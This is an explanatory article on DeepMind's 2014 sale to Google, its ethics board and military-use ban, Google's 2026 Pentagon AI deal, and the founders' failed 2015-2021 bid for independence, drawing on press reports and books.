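# DeepMind's ethics board and its failed bid for independence from Google

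## The sale to Google and what a parent company controls

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Google bought the company in January 2014. According to press reports, the founders made the sale conditional on an ethics and safety review board and on limits to military use. From 2015 they also negotiated for a structure that would end Google's sole control of their most powerful technology, but the talks ended in 2021 without agreement. The lab now operates as Google DeepMind, builds Google's Gemini models and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

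### The founders and their worry

Hassabis, born in north London in 1976, was a chess prodigy who later wrote commercial video games and ran a game studio. After the studio closed in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a New Zealander already deeply interested in AGI. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's school years. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In 2010, many people thought general AI was science fiction and decades away, as Hassabis recalled in a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published.

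The founders therefore looked for money among the few investors who took the idea seriously. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, recounts how Hassabis spent a year trying to get a speaking slot at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. He wanted a minute with its funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. He was unlikely to urge restraint, since a year earlier he had told the same conference that his biggest fear was the Singularity taking too long to arrive.

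Hassabis told TIME that he worried about hostile people or states using the technology for harm, and about increasingly autonomous systems escaping their makers' control (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Neither worry is about corporations as such. The objection to corporate ownership is clearer in accounts of the later talks with Google. Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the lab's leaders feared a single corporate entity would control the powerful AI they were researching. This fear is closely related to the first two, because a sole owner decides who may buy the technology and whether to slow down when the researchers think it unsafe to go on.

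The three founders do not seem to have pushed equally hard for an ethics and safety board. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes Suleyman as the keenest of the lab's leaders to push Google into accepting one.

### The sale

Facebook was also reportedly in serious talks to buy DeepMind in late 2013. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m*, written when the deal became public, could not explain why those talks had failed. Hassabis has since discussed with Fortune why he chose Google over a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta). According to Hodson, he did not have to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a business model in which the company would make games to pay for research. With a higher offer and no urgent need for money, he was in a good position to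 ask for unusual terms, so it is at least plausible that Google agreed to some.

Reports of the price range from more than $400 million to about $650 million. MIT Technology Review (2014) reported the lower figure within days of the news. A week later, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) put the price at $400 million to $500 million. Later that year, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* put it above $600 million, and Hodson gives $600 million. Early investors did very well at any of these prices. Hodson reports a return of 5,000% and estimates that Hassabis's own stock was probably worth around £100 million.

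Google bought DeepMind for its researchers. The company had almost no commercial products, and MIT Technology Review treated the purchase as a way to acquire one of the largest concentrations of researchers in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains layered networks on large amounts of data. In return, the researchers got more money and computing power than they could have raised alone. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, compared with the £2 million of venture money in Hodson's account, and Alphabet covered the loss. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran on Google's own AI chips. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating, and according to Hodson, he expected DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, with access to Google's cash and computers but without losing control.

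Two reported conditions of the sale were meant to secure part of that control. Google would set up an ethics and safety review board (the ethics board) to guard against abuse of DeepMind's technology, and it would accept a ban on military use. Perrigo describes the ban as a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes, though other sources word its scope differently. The ban was topical because Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including the military contractor Boston Dynamics (Lin and Selinger, 2014, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*).

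### What a sole shareholder can do

After the sale, DeepMind remained a British limited company, but with a single shareholder. The Companies Act 2006 gives such a shareholder a great deal of power without any special agreement. A majority of the votes is enough to remove a director at any time, whatever the company has promised that director, although the director may be owed compensation. Three quarters of the votes are enough to rewrite the articles of association, the company's internal constitution. Founders can "entrench" a clause to make it harder to amend, but the Act lets shareholders change an entrenched clause if they all agree, so a sole shareholder can change it alone.

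A parent company can also control a subsidiary less visibly, through funding. DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone, so its research depended on a parent willing to fund the difference. A parent in that position can end a project without forbidding it, by leaving it out of the next budget. Hodson found researchers privately wondering whether DeepMind would be "Porated", after Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, who had a reputation for cutting loss-making subsidiaries.

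The parent company also decides who manages the lab and on what terms people work there. One of Hodson's sources suggested that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026 to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis described the move as his own decision, but Pichai decided what followed and did not appoint a new chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to DeepMind engineers who saw this as a further loss of independence.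 A Google spokesperson disputed that reading and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, though any such autonomy is granted by Google.

The code, patents and trained models that employees produce in their work normally belong to the company that employs them, and that company's owner can have this intellectual property licensed or transferred elsewhere in the group. For a lab that hopes to build AGI, this matters more than the parent's other powers, because whoever controls the intellectual property would control the finished system. Hodson reports that the founders tried to withhold this right from Google through a contract that stopped it from taking over the technology unilaterally.

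Hodson acknowledges that ownership has practical limits. Many of the staff felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. If Google had driven them out, its competitors would have hired the researchers and it would have lost most of the value of an expensive purchase. The lab's successes also brought Google good publicity when it badly needed some. These gave the lab real influence, but such influence has to be renewed constantly, and it weakens when staff have other reasons to leave. Nolan reports that in a single week of June 2026, Google lost a leader of the Gemini project to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic.

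### Who could enforce a promise

The founders can insist on their conditions before a sale by refusing to sign. They lose that power once they sign, and the buyer's promises then depend largely on whether someone else can enforce them.

If Google made its promises to DeepMind, the company, a breach would give DeepMind a claim against Google, but DeepMind's directors would decide whether to sue, and Google can replace them. If Google made the promises to the founders personally, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman could sue in their own names. That would be better, but they would be suing their employer, perhaps while still owed part of the payment for the company, over a harm that had mostly fallen on other people. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the claimant's own loss, and a founder's financial loss from an army using his software is hard to calculate. A court order to stop would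 be more useful, provided that the founders learned of the breach in time. The founders could also waive the promise or trade it for something else in a later negotiation.

A parent company finds it harder to override outsiders who have rights of their own, as a small episode at DeepMind shows. In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind Health, which supplied British hospitals with an app for monitoring patients, would become part of it. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. A DeepMind statement said everyone had agreed to the merger, but people close to the health team described angry employees. The employees had no veto, but the hospitals had a limited one, since DeepMind conceded that their contracts would pass to Google only with their consent.

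With no outside enforcer, much depended on who ran Google. In 2014 that was Larry Page, its co-founder and chief executive. Hassabis told him that DeepMind might prove the most important acquisition in Google's history, and Page was sympathetic. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early on that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

In 2015 Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin reorganised the business under a holding company, Alphabet. Google became its largest subsidiary, and the more speculative ventures became semi-independent companies, which Alphabet calls "bets". Page became chief executive of Alphabet and Pichai took over Google. The new structure gave DeepMind's founders a model for gaining some distance from Google while keeping the same ultimate owner, and their own talks about independence began that year. It did not reduce the owner's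 legal rights. In December 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet as well, so any understanding that had depended on Page's goodwill now needed Pichai's.

### Where the evidence comes from

No one has published the contracts. Outsiders' knowledge of the terms comes from journalists and the participants, whose accounts vary in quality.

News of the ethics board first came from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, in January 2014. Google confirmed the purchase at the time but not the board. Within days, the ethicists Lin and Selinger asked what DeepMind could be so worried about and remarked that a lack of information breeds gossip. The board's existence is still well attested, because the founders later discussed it under their own names. Hassabis did so in press interviews, and Suleyman told Wired UK that it dealt with long-term questions about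 AGI, as Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported. The board's membership is less well documented. After the sale, the Guardian asked both companies several times to be more open about the board and got a single answer on the record.

Hodson's 2019 article is the main public source for a written contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It draws on 25 people, most of them anonymous because their employers had not authorised them to talk. Hassabis refused several requests for an interview. The description of the contract rests on one person "familiar with the transaction". DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the earliest days. A single source is weak evidence for a legal document, but this one could name the agreement and say that senior barristers in London drafted it, so they probably had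 some real access.

Parmy Olson's May 2021 Wall Street Journal report on the end of the independence talks also relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, including for its account of what Hassabis told staff on a video call. The companies put a few facts on the record, such as the names of two executives connected with a separate review board inside Google. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, brought Olson's report to a wider audience.

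Evidence for the ban on military use includes Perrigo's 2025 interview with Hassabis. Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract in 2014 under which Google would not use the technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised since. Hassabis said he had not, and defended working with governments. He had an easy opportunity to dispute that the contract had existed and did not take it, but this does not confirm the contract's wording.

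The fullest account is Mallaby's book, *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow, says that he spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis and also interviewed rivals, mentors, business partners and an "estranged cofounder", presumably Suleyman. The LessWrong reviewer found most of the book carefully researched. Its account of the negotiations has an advantage over the earlier journalism because Hassabis, a principal in them, speaks under his own name. However, he was speaking years after he had failed to win independence from Google, and he was still running the lab for the company.

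## The ethics board and the ban on military use

Under the terms of the sale, the ethics board was to judge uses of the technology as they came up, while the ban on military use ruled out one kind of use in advance. The board's value therefore depended on who sat on it, what Google showed them and whether its decisions were binding. A ban doesn't need members or meetings, but its drafters have to predict which uses will matter years later, and someone still has to notice a breach and object.

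### What the ethics board could decide

An ethics board may have the power to block a company's plans, or it may only give advice. Patrick Lin, one of the ethicists who questioned Google's secrecy in 2014, preferred an advisory board. According to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, he thought it should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider. Such advice helps well-meaning engineers who have overlooked something, but it does little to stop an owner who has heard the objection and wants to proceed anyway.

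The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement went much further, if Hodson's source described it correctly. Google and DeepMind signed it in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. The source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was far from cosmetic. By that account, Google gave up the control a sole shareholder normally has, though only over this one technology.

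However, the board's control applied only to AGI, which did not exist. Hodson does not define "core AGI technology" or say who would decide whether a system qualified. These details matter because a company that wanted to keep the board out could say that its latest system fell short. The definition of AGI has not become easier to agree on since. In 2025, Hassabis complained to Perrigo that people had watered it down, sometimes to raise money. The board would also have had no say over the many useful and saleable systems that DeepMind built on the way to AGI.

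Another of Hodson's sources, who was close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the board. They understood the technology and had fought for the safeguard, but they also worked for the company they were supposed to restrain. Hodson does not report whether a founder who left, as Suleyman later did, would keep his seat.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board took a long time to form. In late 2014, 9to5Google reported that Hassabis was still setting it up. According to Mallaby's history, it first met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale and had warned publicly about the dangers of AI.

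Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk lists Hassabis, Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present. A 2023 New York Times article by Cade Metz and colleagues describes part of the discussion. Suleyman warned that the public would turn on Google as AI destroyed jobs, and said the company would have to share its wealth. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it took away. According to Isaacson, Musk came away convinced that Google had no intention of accepting limits on its power, and the group never met again.

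In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Sam Altman and others, and Hoffman was among its first donors. Musk already distrusted Page on AI safety, so the meeting is unlikely to have been his only reason. But the board needed to see DeepMind's most sensitive research to do its job, and two of its outside members were now backing a competitor. Google would have had good commercial reasons to exclude them even if it had taken the board entirely seriously.

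Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) gives a later date, saying the board was convened in early 2016. Both dates could be right if the companies formed a new board, without Musk, after the SpaceX meeting. Hodson's report that the founders had seats in 2019 would fit that too, but no source describes such a change, and one of the dates may be wrong. A Guardian article reproduced in the blog post *deep mind* (2018) says that DeepMind consistently refused to name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had officially met. This secrecy made the board almost useless as a public safeguard, because outsiders could not tell whether it had approved a project, objected and been overruled, or never heard of it.

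### The research unit and Google's own review board

In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, a name easily confused with the ethics board's. Legassick and Harding (2017) argued in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work, which the unit was to study. Silicon Republic noted that the unit was not the board promised in 2014, and nobody has reported that the unit could block a project or a sale.

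When the independence talks ended in 2021, DeepMind's leaders pointed staff to yet another body. According to Olson's Wall Street Journal report, this was a review board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, that would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's AI work. Executives can stop a project, so this board may have had more practical power than the 2014 one. But they would be exercising Google's authority, and the founders had wanted protection from Google. The founders' plan, the 3-3-3 board, would have given three of nine seats to independent members.

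### What the ban forbids

Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." The quote appears in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. Perrigo's version mentions military and weapons purposes but not intelligence, a difference that would matter if the customer were a civilian spy agency.

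Two later commitments are narrower than the ban on military use, though people often discuss them as if they were the same promise. Google's AI Principles of 2018 ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, from the same year, covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. DeepMind signed it as an organisation, and its three founders and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed individually. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.

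The differences show up in three cases: a weapon's targeting system, software that analyses drone footage, and office software for a defence ministry.

| Commitment | Targeting system | Drone footage | Office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 condition, in Hassabis's wording | Forbidden | Forbidden if the user is a military or intelligence service | Probably forbidden, though a lawyer could argue that payroll or email is not a military purpose |
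| AI Principles, 2018 | Forbidden if the weapon is meant to injure people | Depends on whether the footage guides attacks and whether the surveillance breaks accepted norms | Allowed |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Forbidden if the weapon attacks without human intervention | Allowed, unless it supports such a weapon | Allowed |
| AI Principles since 2025 | Google weighs benefits against risks | Google weighs benefits against risks | Google weighs benefits against risks |

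Software that analyses drone footage is the hardest case to classify, because the same program can count lorries on a road, help rescuers find survivors or pick out a car for a missile strike. A company can apply a ban on military purposes by checking who the customer is, but to apply a ban on weapons it must trace how the software's output is used, which a supplier to a secret programme usually cannot do.

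The commitments also differ in scope. The 2014 condition reportedly applied to DeepMind's technology anywhere in Google, while the AI Principles applied to the whole company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined lab builds Gemini. The old condition would now cover most of Google's advanced AI if Gemini counts as technology "coming out of DeepMind", but it may cover very little that Google still sells if Gemini does not.

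### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's first big dispute over military AI concerned Project Maven, in which it helped the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone video. A ban limited to DeepMind's technology would not have stopped Google from using other tools for Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and in 2018 pressure from staff forced Google to decide not to renew the contract. Clifford, in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, concluded that scarce talent acts as a form of governance even in companies where shareholders have little control.

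Google published the AI Principles in the aftermath. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner credits them with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year. But Google had written the principles itself and could change them.

On February 4, 2025, Google published a new version of its AI principles that no longer contained the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-authored the post announcing it. Two months later, he defended working with governments to the journalist Billy Perrigo, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that no one could take the survival of democratic values for granted any more. He added that anyone could now use capable open-source models for any purpose. He said the company planned to concentrate its custom work on fields such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty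 to help.

Hassabis added that the principles had not changed, because the company had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions and left the principles unchanged. Turner is right about the text. A weighing test may well have been there from the start, but in 2018 Google also named uses that it would refuse without any weighing. After the change, Google reviewed each case itself. Hassabis's point about open-source models is reasonable for ordinary office software but weaker for Google's most capable systems, which a military customer would value partly because they are better than what anyone can download.

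### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful" uses of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI reached agreements for classified work.

Google did withdraw from one military project in this period, a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It pulled out on February 11, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Turner's longer essay quotes a Bloomberg report, based on internal records, that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". So its internal review could apparently stop a project when the use was clear from the start. Reviewers have much less information about use when they assess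 a general licence for classified work.

Google signed such a licence at 4 p.m. on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The news site The Information reported the terms the next day, citing a person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the main term, which lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters noted that work on classified networks can include weapons targeting.

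Under the reported contract, the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google gets no veto over how the government uses the technology. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

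Turner reads the "should not" clause as non-binding. The reported wording supports him, since drafters normally write "shall not" to create a duty. Even if the clause binds the Pentagon, it permits a targeting system as long as a human exercises "appropriate" oversight, and the contract as reported does not let Google overrule the government's view of what is appropriate. Uses involving drone footage or office software need only be lawful. However, the full contract is classified and may contain stricter terms that the source did not mention.

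Google defended the agreement, saying in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) that it was proud to belong to a broad consortium of AI labs and cloud companies supporting national security. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google had amended an existing contract and that the deal included access to its models through an API, or software interface. The company also said that offering commercial models in this way, on industry-standard terms, was responsible. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the staff's concerns the day after the signing, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026).

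Fortune (2026) set out a more practical case for signing. Several large competitors had accepted similar terms, and refusing could have brought legal and business risks, as Anthropic had just discovered. The argument is serious because the Pentagon would have had other suppliers whatever Google did, so refusing would probably have hurt Google more than the military. But by the same reasoning, a company could justify breaking almost any promise that its competitors had declined to make. The appeal to industry standards has a similar weakness, since the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms had set the standard.

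Turner also doubts that API access means much in practice. Normally a provider can see requests to its models and refuse some of them. Turner guesses that Google instead supplies servers inside an isolated military network, where it could not watch what users do. Isolation is a standard requirement for classified systems, which supports his guess.

### Protests and resignations

Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. In February he organised a petition, signed by about 250 employees, asking Dean to stop any agreement that crossed basic red lines. In March he persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. He then used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal with two limits on government use: human control over targeting, and no AI profiling of people who were not already under investigation. Under the proposal, a seven-person body would advise the chief scientist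 on defence contracts. It would have no veto, but a yearly report to AI staff would list every case in which leaders overrode its advice.

On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but told Turner he would not hear back for months, and the senior staff never gave him an answer. On the day Google signed the Pentagon deal, more than 560 employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and the number of signatories soon passed 600. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, and he left on June 9.

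His account is one-sided, and he admits that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign is speculation. But the New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the Maven protest and the employees' court brief. Staff pressure evidently made Google a less attractive supplier, but it did not stop the deal.

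A Google director also resigned over the military contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Turner identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who ran platform security for Android. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, recounts that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the Pentagon deal became public. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several more workers who had resigned or were about to.

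Some of those who stayed turned to employment law. On November 12 two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership. The company says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The company could not dissolve a recognised union as it can an internal review board, though the union would have no veto over a Pentagon contract.

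### Whether the 2014 condition still applied

No one has shown that the 2014 ban was still legally in force when Google signed with the Pentagon. Perrigo wrote in 2025 that the pledge "is no more", but did not say how or when it had ended. Hassabis did not tell Perrigo whether the contract still bound Google. Turner's claim that Google DeepMind broke its founding promise is a fair moral charge if Hassabis described the condition accurately, but it does not establish a breach of contract.

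The condition may have expired, or the parties may have cancelled it during a later reorganisation. It may survive in a form that does not cover Gemini. Google may also be in breach, and nobody with the right to sue has done so. A court would need the original contract and any amendments to choose between these explanations, and there is no public record of anyone bringing such a case. The founders would be the obvious people to sue, but Hassabis helped to announce the end of the weapons prohibition, so he seems unlikely to enforce the clause even if it is still valid.

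## The bid for independence, 2015 to 2021

Even on the most generous account of the ethics board's powers, Google still owned DeepMind and ran everything short of AGI. In 2015, the year the board met at SpaceX, the founders began to ask for a change in who owned or directed the laboratory. According to Mallaby's history, DeepMind's code name for these talks was Project Mario. The talks lasted about six years and twice produced a term sheet, which outlines the main points of a deal, but never led to final contracts.

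### Three ways to organise the lab

The most modest proposal would have made DeepMind a separate company within Alphabet, as happened with Google's self-driving car project when it became Waymo. Alphabet would still have owned and funded the lab, but a new board would have directed it, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents (the 3-3-3 board).

No one has reported the board's voting rule. If five of the nine votes decided a question and each side voted together, either side would have needed two of the three independents to win a dispute. The independents could have settled disagreements between DeepMind and Alphabet, but they could not have passed anything alone or stopped a plan that both sides supported, because the two sides had six votes between them. Under that rule, the board would have protected the founders from Google better than it protected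 the public from plans the founders and Google agreed on.

With a higher threshold of six votes, either side would have needed all three independents to win a vote. With a threshold of seven, even their support would not have been enough, and DeepMind and Alphabet would each have held a veto. A veto would have suited founders who mainly wanted to prevent misuse, but Alphabet would have found it much harder to accept in a lab it was paying for.

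The method of choosing the independents matters as much as the voting rule. If Alphabet appointed them, it could pick two who shared its views and have its five votes. If both sides had to approve each name, either could keep a seat empty by refusing every candidate. With two seats empty and five votes still required, neither side could win a disputed vote, and the lab would carry on as before. Independents who chose their own successors would be harder for either side to control, but they would be accountable to nobody. As sole shareholder, Alphabet could also have dismissed the independents. To prevent this, the founders would have needed someone other than Alphabet to hold a share with special voting rights, or a contract that an outsider could enforce.

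DeepMind's experience with independent oversight had been mixed. Suleyman, one of the lab's founders, had set up an Independent Review Panel for its health division, and one member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Hodson reports, citing several people familiar with the event, that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind's spokesperson had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who headed the panel, defended it by saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Still, if Hodson's account is right, Suleyman was refusing outsiders a formal say over his own division while asking Google to accept one over the whole lab.

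The most drastic proposal was to leave Google and start again as a company limited by guarantee. This British legal form, common among nonprofits, has members instead of shareholders. The members promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails, and they normally elect its directors. Because such a company has no shares, nobody can buy control of it by buying them, but it also cannot raise money by selling them. Under this plan it would have paid no dividends, so its backers would have had to give money without the usual hope of a return.

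In Mallaby's account, Pichai proposed a compromise that would split the lab. Its applied work would move into Google, and its research would become a "global interest company". This was the founders' name for an independent DeepMind that served the public, and it has no meaning in company law. According to *Dominavimas* (2025), the Lithuanian edition of Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), the founders compared the new body to the United Nations and the Gates Foundation. Google would hold part of the shares and have an exclusive licence to the technology.

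| Structure | Who would own the lab | Who would fund it | Who would direct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet company | Alphabet | Alphabet | The 3-3-3 board |
| Walk-away | No one, since the company would have no shareholders | Outside backers, under a $5 billion plan | Directors, normally elected by the members |
| Pichai's split | Google for the applied work, and Google in part for the research company | Google, with $15 billion over ten years for research in the later term sheet | Google for the applied work, and a separate board for research |

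An exclusive licence could have undone much of the independence shown in the last row. A research company that owned its inventions but had licensed every use of them to Google would control little beyond what it studied. Any further control would depend on which uses the licence excluded.

### The first term sheet and the money to leave

The talks produced a term sheet in 2016, while the founders still hoped DeepMind would become an Alphabet company. Google reversed its position that November. It could probably do so without breaking a contract, because the commercial terms in a term sheet usually aren't binding until both sides sign the full agreement.

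People familiar with the effort later said that Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, was among the executives who opposed it, arguing that AI was too strategic to put in a separate company. They also argued that Waymo could expect many customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google. This commercial point was fair and still is. British company filings show that DeepMind's revenues of more than $7.8 billion in the five years to 2024 all came from other parts of Alphabet.

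By January 2017 the founders had a $5 billion plan to leave Google. Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion, according to Mallaby.

DeepMind's accounts give a rough idea of how long the money would have lasted. Without fees from other Alphabet companies, the lab's work in 2017 would have cost its backers about £336 million, or somewhat over $400 million, and at that rate $5 billion would have lasted perhaps eleven years. But costs were rising fast. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* puts the 2019 loss at £477 million, about $660 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted less than eight years and Hoffman's pledge about eighteen months, even if Google had kept buying the lab's services. A new lab would also have had to rent or buy its computers, and the accounts do not show what they would have cost on the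 open market.

### How credible the threat was

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman could have resigned, but DeepMind's code and trained models would have stayed with Google. The founders would have had to start again from what they and their colleagues knew and what DeepMind had already published.

In 2017 the possibility that its researchers would leave gave DeepMind considerable leverage over Google. DeepMind had described many of its methods in scientific papers, and a good team could rebuild a system from its own papers far faster than it had invented it. OpenAI had shown a little over a year earlier that researchers with rich donors could quickly set up a serious laboratory, and several of its first staff had worked at DeepMind. If DeepMind's researchers left, Google would have kept the code but lost many of the people who wrote it.

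The researchers' contracts made a mass departure harder. Olson says many had signed strict agreements not to discuss the company's plans or technology. English courts will also enforce a clause that temporarily bars someone from joining a competitor, provided it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. Senior staff who recruit their colleagues for a rival while still employed risk breaching their duty of loyalty, and the founders would have been doing that. Google could have asked a court to stop them. Even if it had lost, a few months of litigation could have been enough to frighten donors and give Facebook or OpenAI time to make offers to the same researchers.

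Money held people back too, because founders and early employees who left too soon risked losing part of their payment from the 2014 sale.

Even a successful departure would have solved only part of the founders' problem. Google would have kept the old DeepMind and could have hired new people to continue its work without the three who had argued for restraint. The founders would have had full control of any AGI they built, but no say over Google's. If the danger was a single company with a powerful system, leaving might have created a second lab and a race between the two.

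The threat was real but weaker than the sums of money suggest. Google could lose a lot of talent, which gave Pichai a reason to keep negotiating and perhaps to offer his split. But the threat could not force him to hand over the technology, and it would weaken as the research needed more computing power.

### The announcement at Aviemore

The founders presented their plan to staff in mid-2017, at a retreat in the Scottish Highlands. Mallaby says it took place at Aviemore in June, with about 500 people. Olson says it was in May, with more than 300. June fits her own chronology better, since she puts the retreat a few weeks after AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie, which ended on May 27.

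Google hoped that displaying its advanced technology at the match would help it get back into the Chinese market. According to former employees, Hassabis was uneasy about a second contest because a win would look like another machine crushing a human, while a defeat would spoil the success in Korea. He and Pichai agreed to present the match as a test of a new version of AlphaGo that ran on a single computer with a Google chip. AlphaGo won all three games. On stage, Schmidt recommended TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, to Chinese internet companies, but the authorities blocked the broadcast for almost everyone in China. Olson concludes that the attention AlphaGo attracted made DeepMind more valuable to Alphabet. This gave Alphabet more reason to keep DeepMind while its founders were trying to leave.

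At the retreat they told staff that DeepMind would become a global interest company and gave a date for completing the separation. The researchers were delighted, according to people who were there. They would keep the salaries and benefits of a technology company while working for the public good.

Google had not agreed to this. Mallaby reports that, also in June, Google returned the founders' proposal marked up with its own deletions and changes. Such edits are ordinary in a negotiation and do not rule out a deal. But the founders had promised their staff an outcome that required Google's agreement, and if the talks failed, they would lose some of the staff loyalty that gave them influence over Google.

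They also asked for strict secrecy. Olson reports that employees were not supposed to discuss the separation even inside the company. They sometimes used the code name "watermelon" or kept to encrypted apps such as Signal, and some managers advised against mentioning the plan on Google's own services, including Gmail. The secrecy seems to have worked for a while, since Hodson's article of March 2019 drew on inside sources but does not mention the plan.

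In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, Olson said that DeepMind wanted an ethics board of very senior outsiders to govern the new organisation if it ever reached AGI. The lab approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and others connected with the UN and universities. Some agreed to serve, though Olson did not say which. Unlike the 2014 ethics board, this one would have had members whom Google could not easily ignore. However, a former president has no expertise in machine learning and would have relied on DeepMind's staff to explain when a system had become dangerous.

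### The second term sheet

A new term sheet in 2018 provided for $15 billion over ten years. The total was three times the budget of the walk-away plan, and the average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice the lab's 2019 loss. If Google had signed a binding contract on those terms, it would have lost the power to discipline the lab through its annual budget for those ten years. After that, the lab would have needed a new agreement, probably with Google again.

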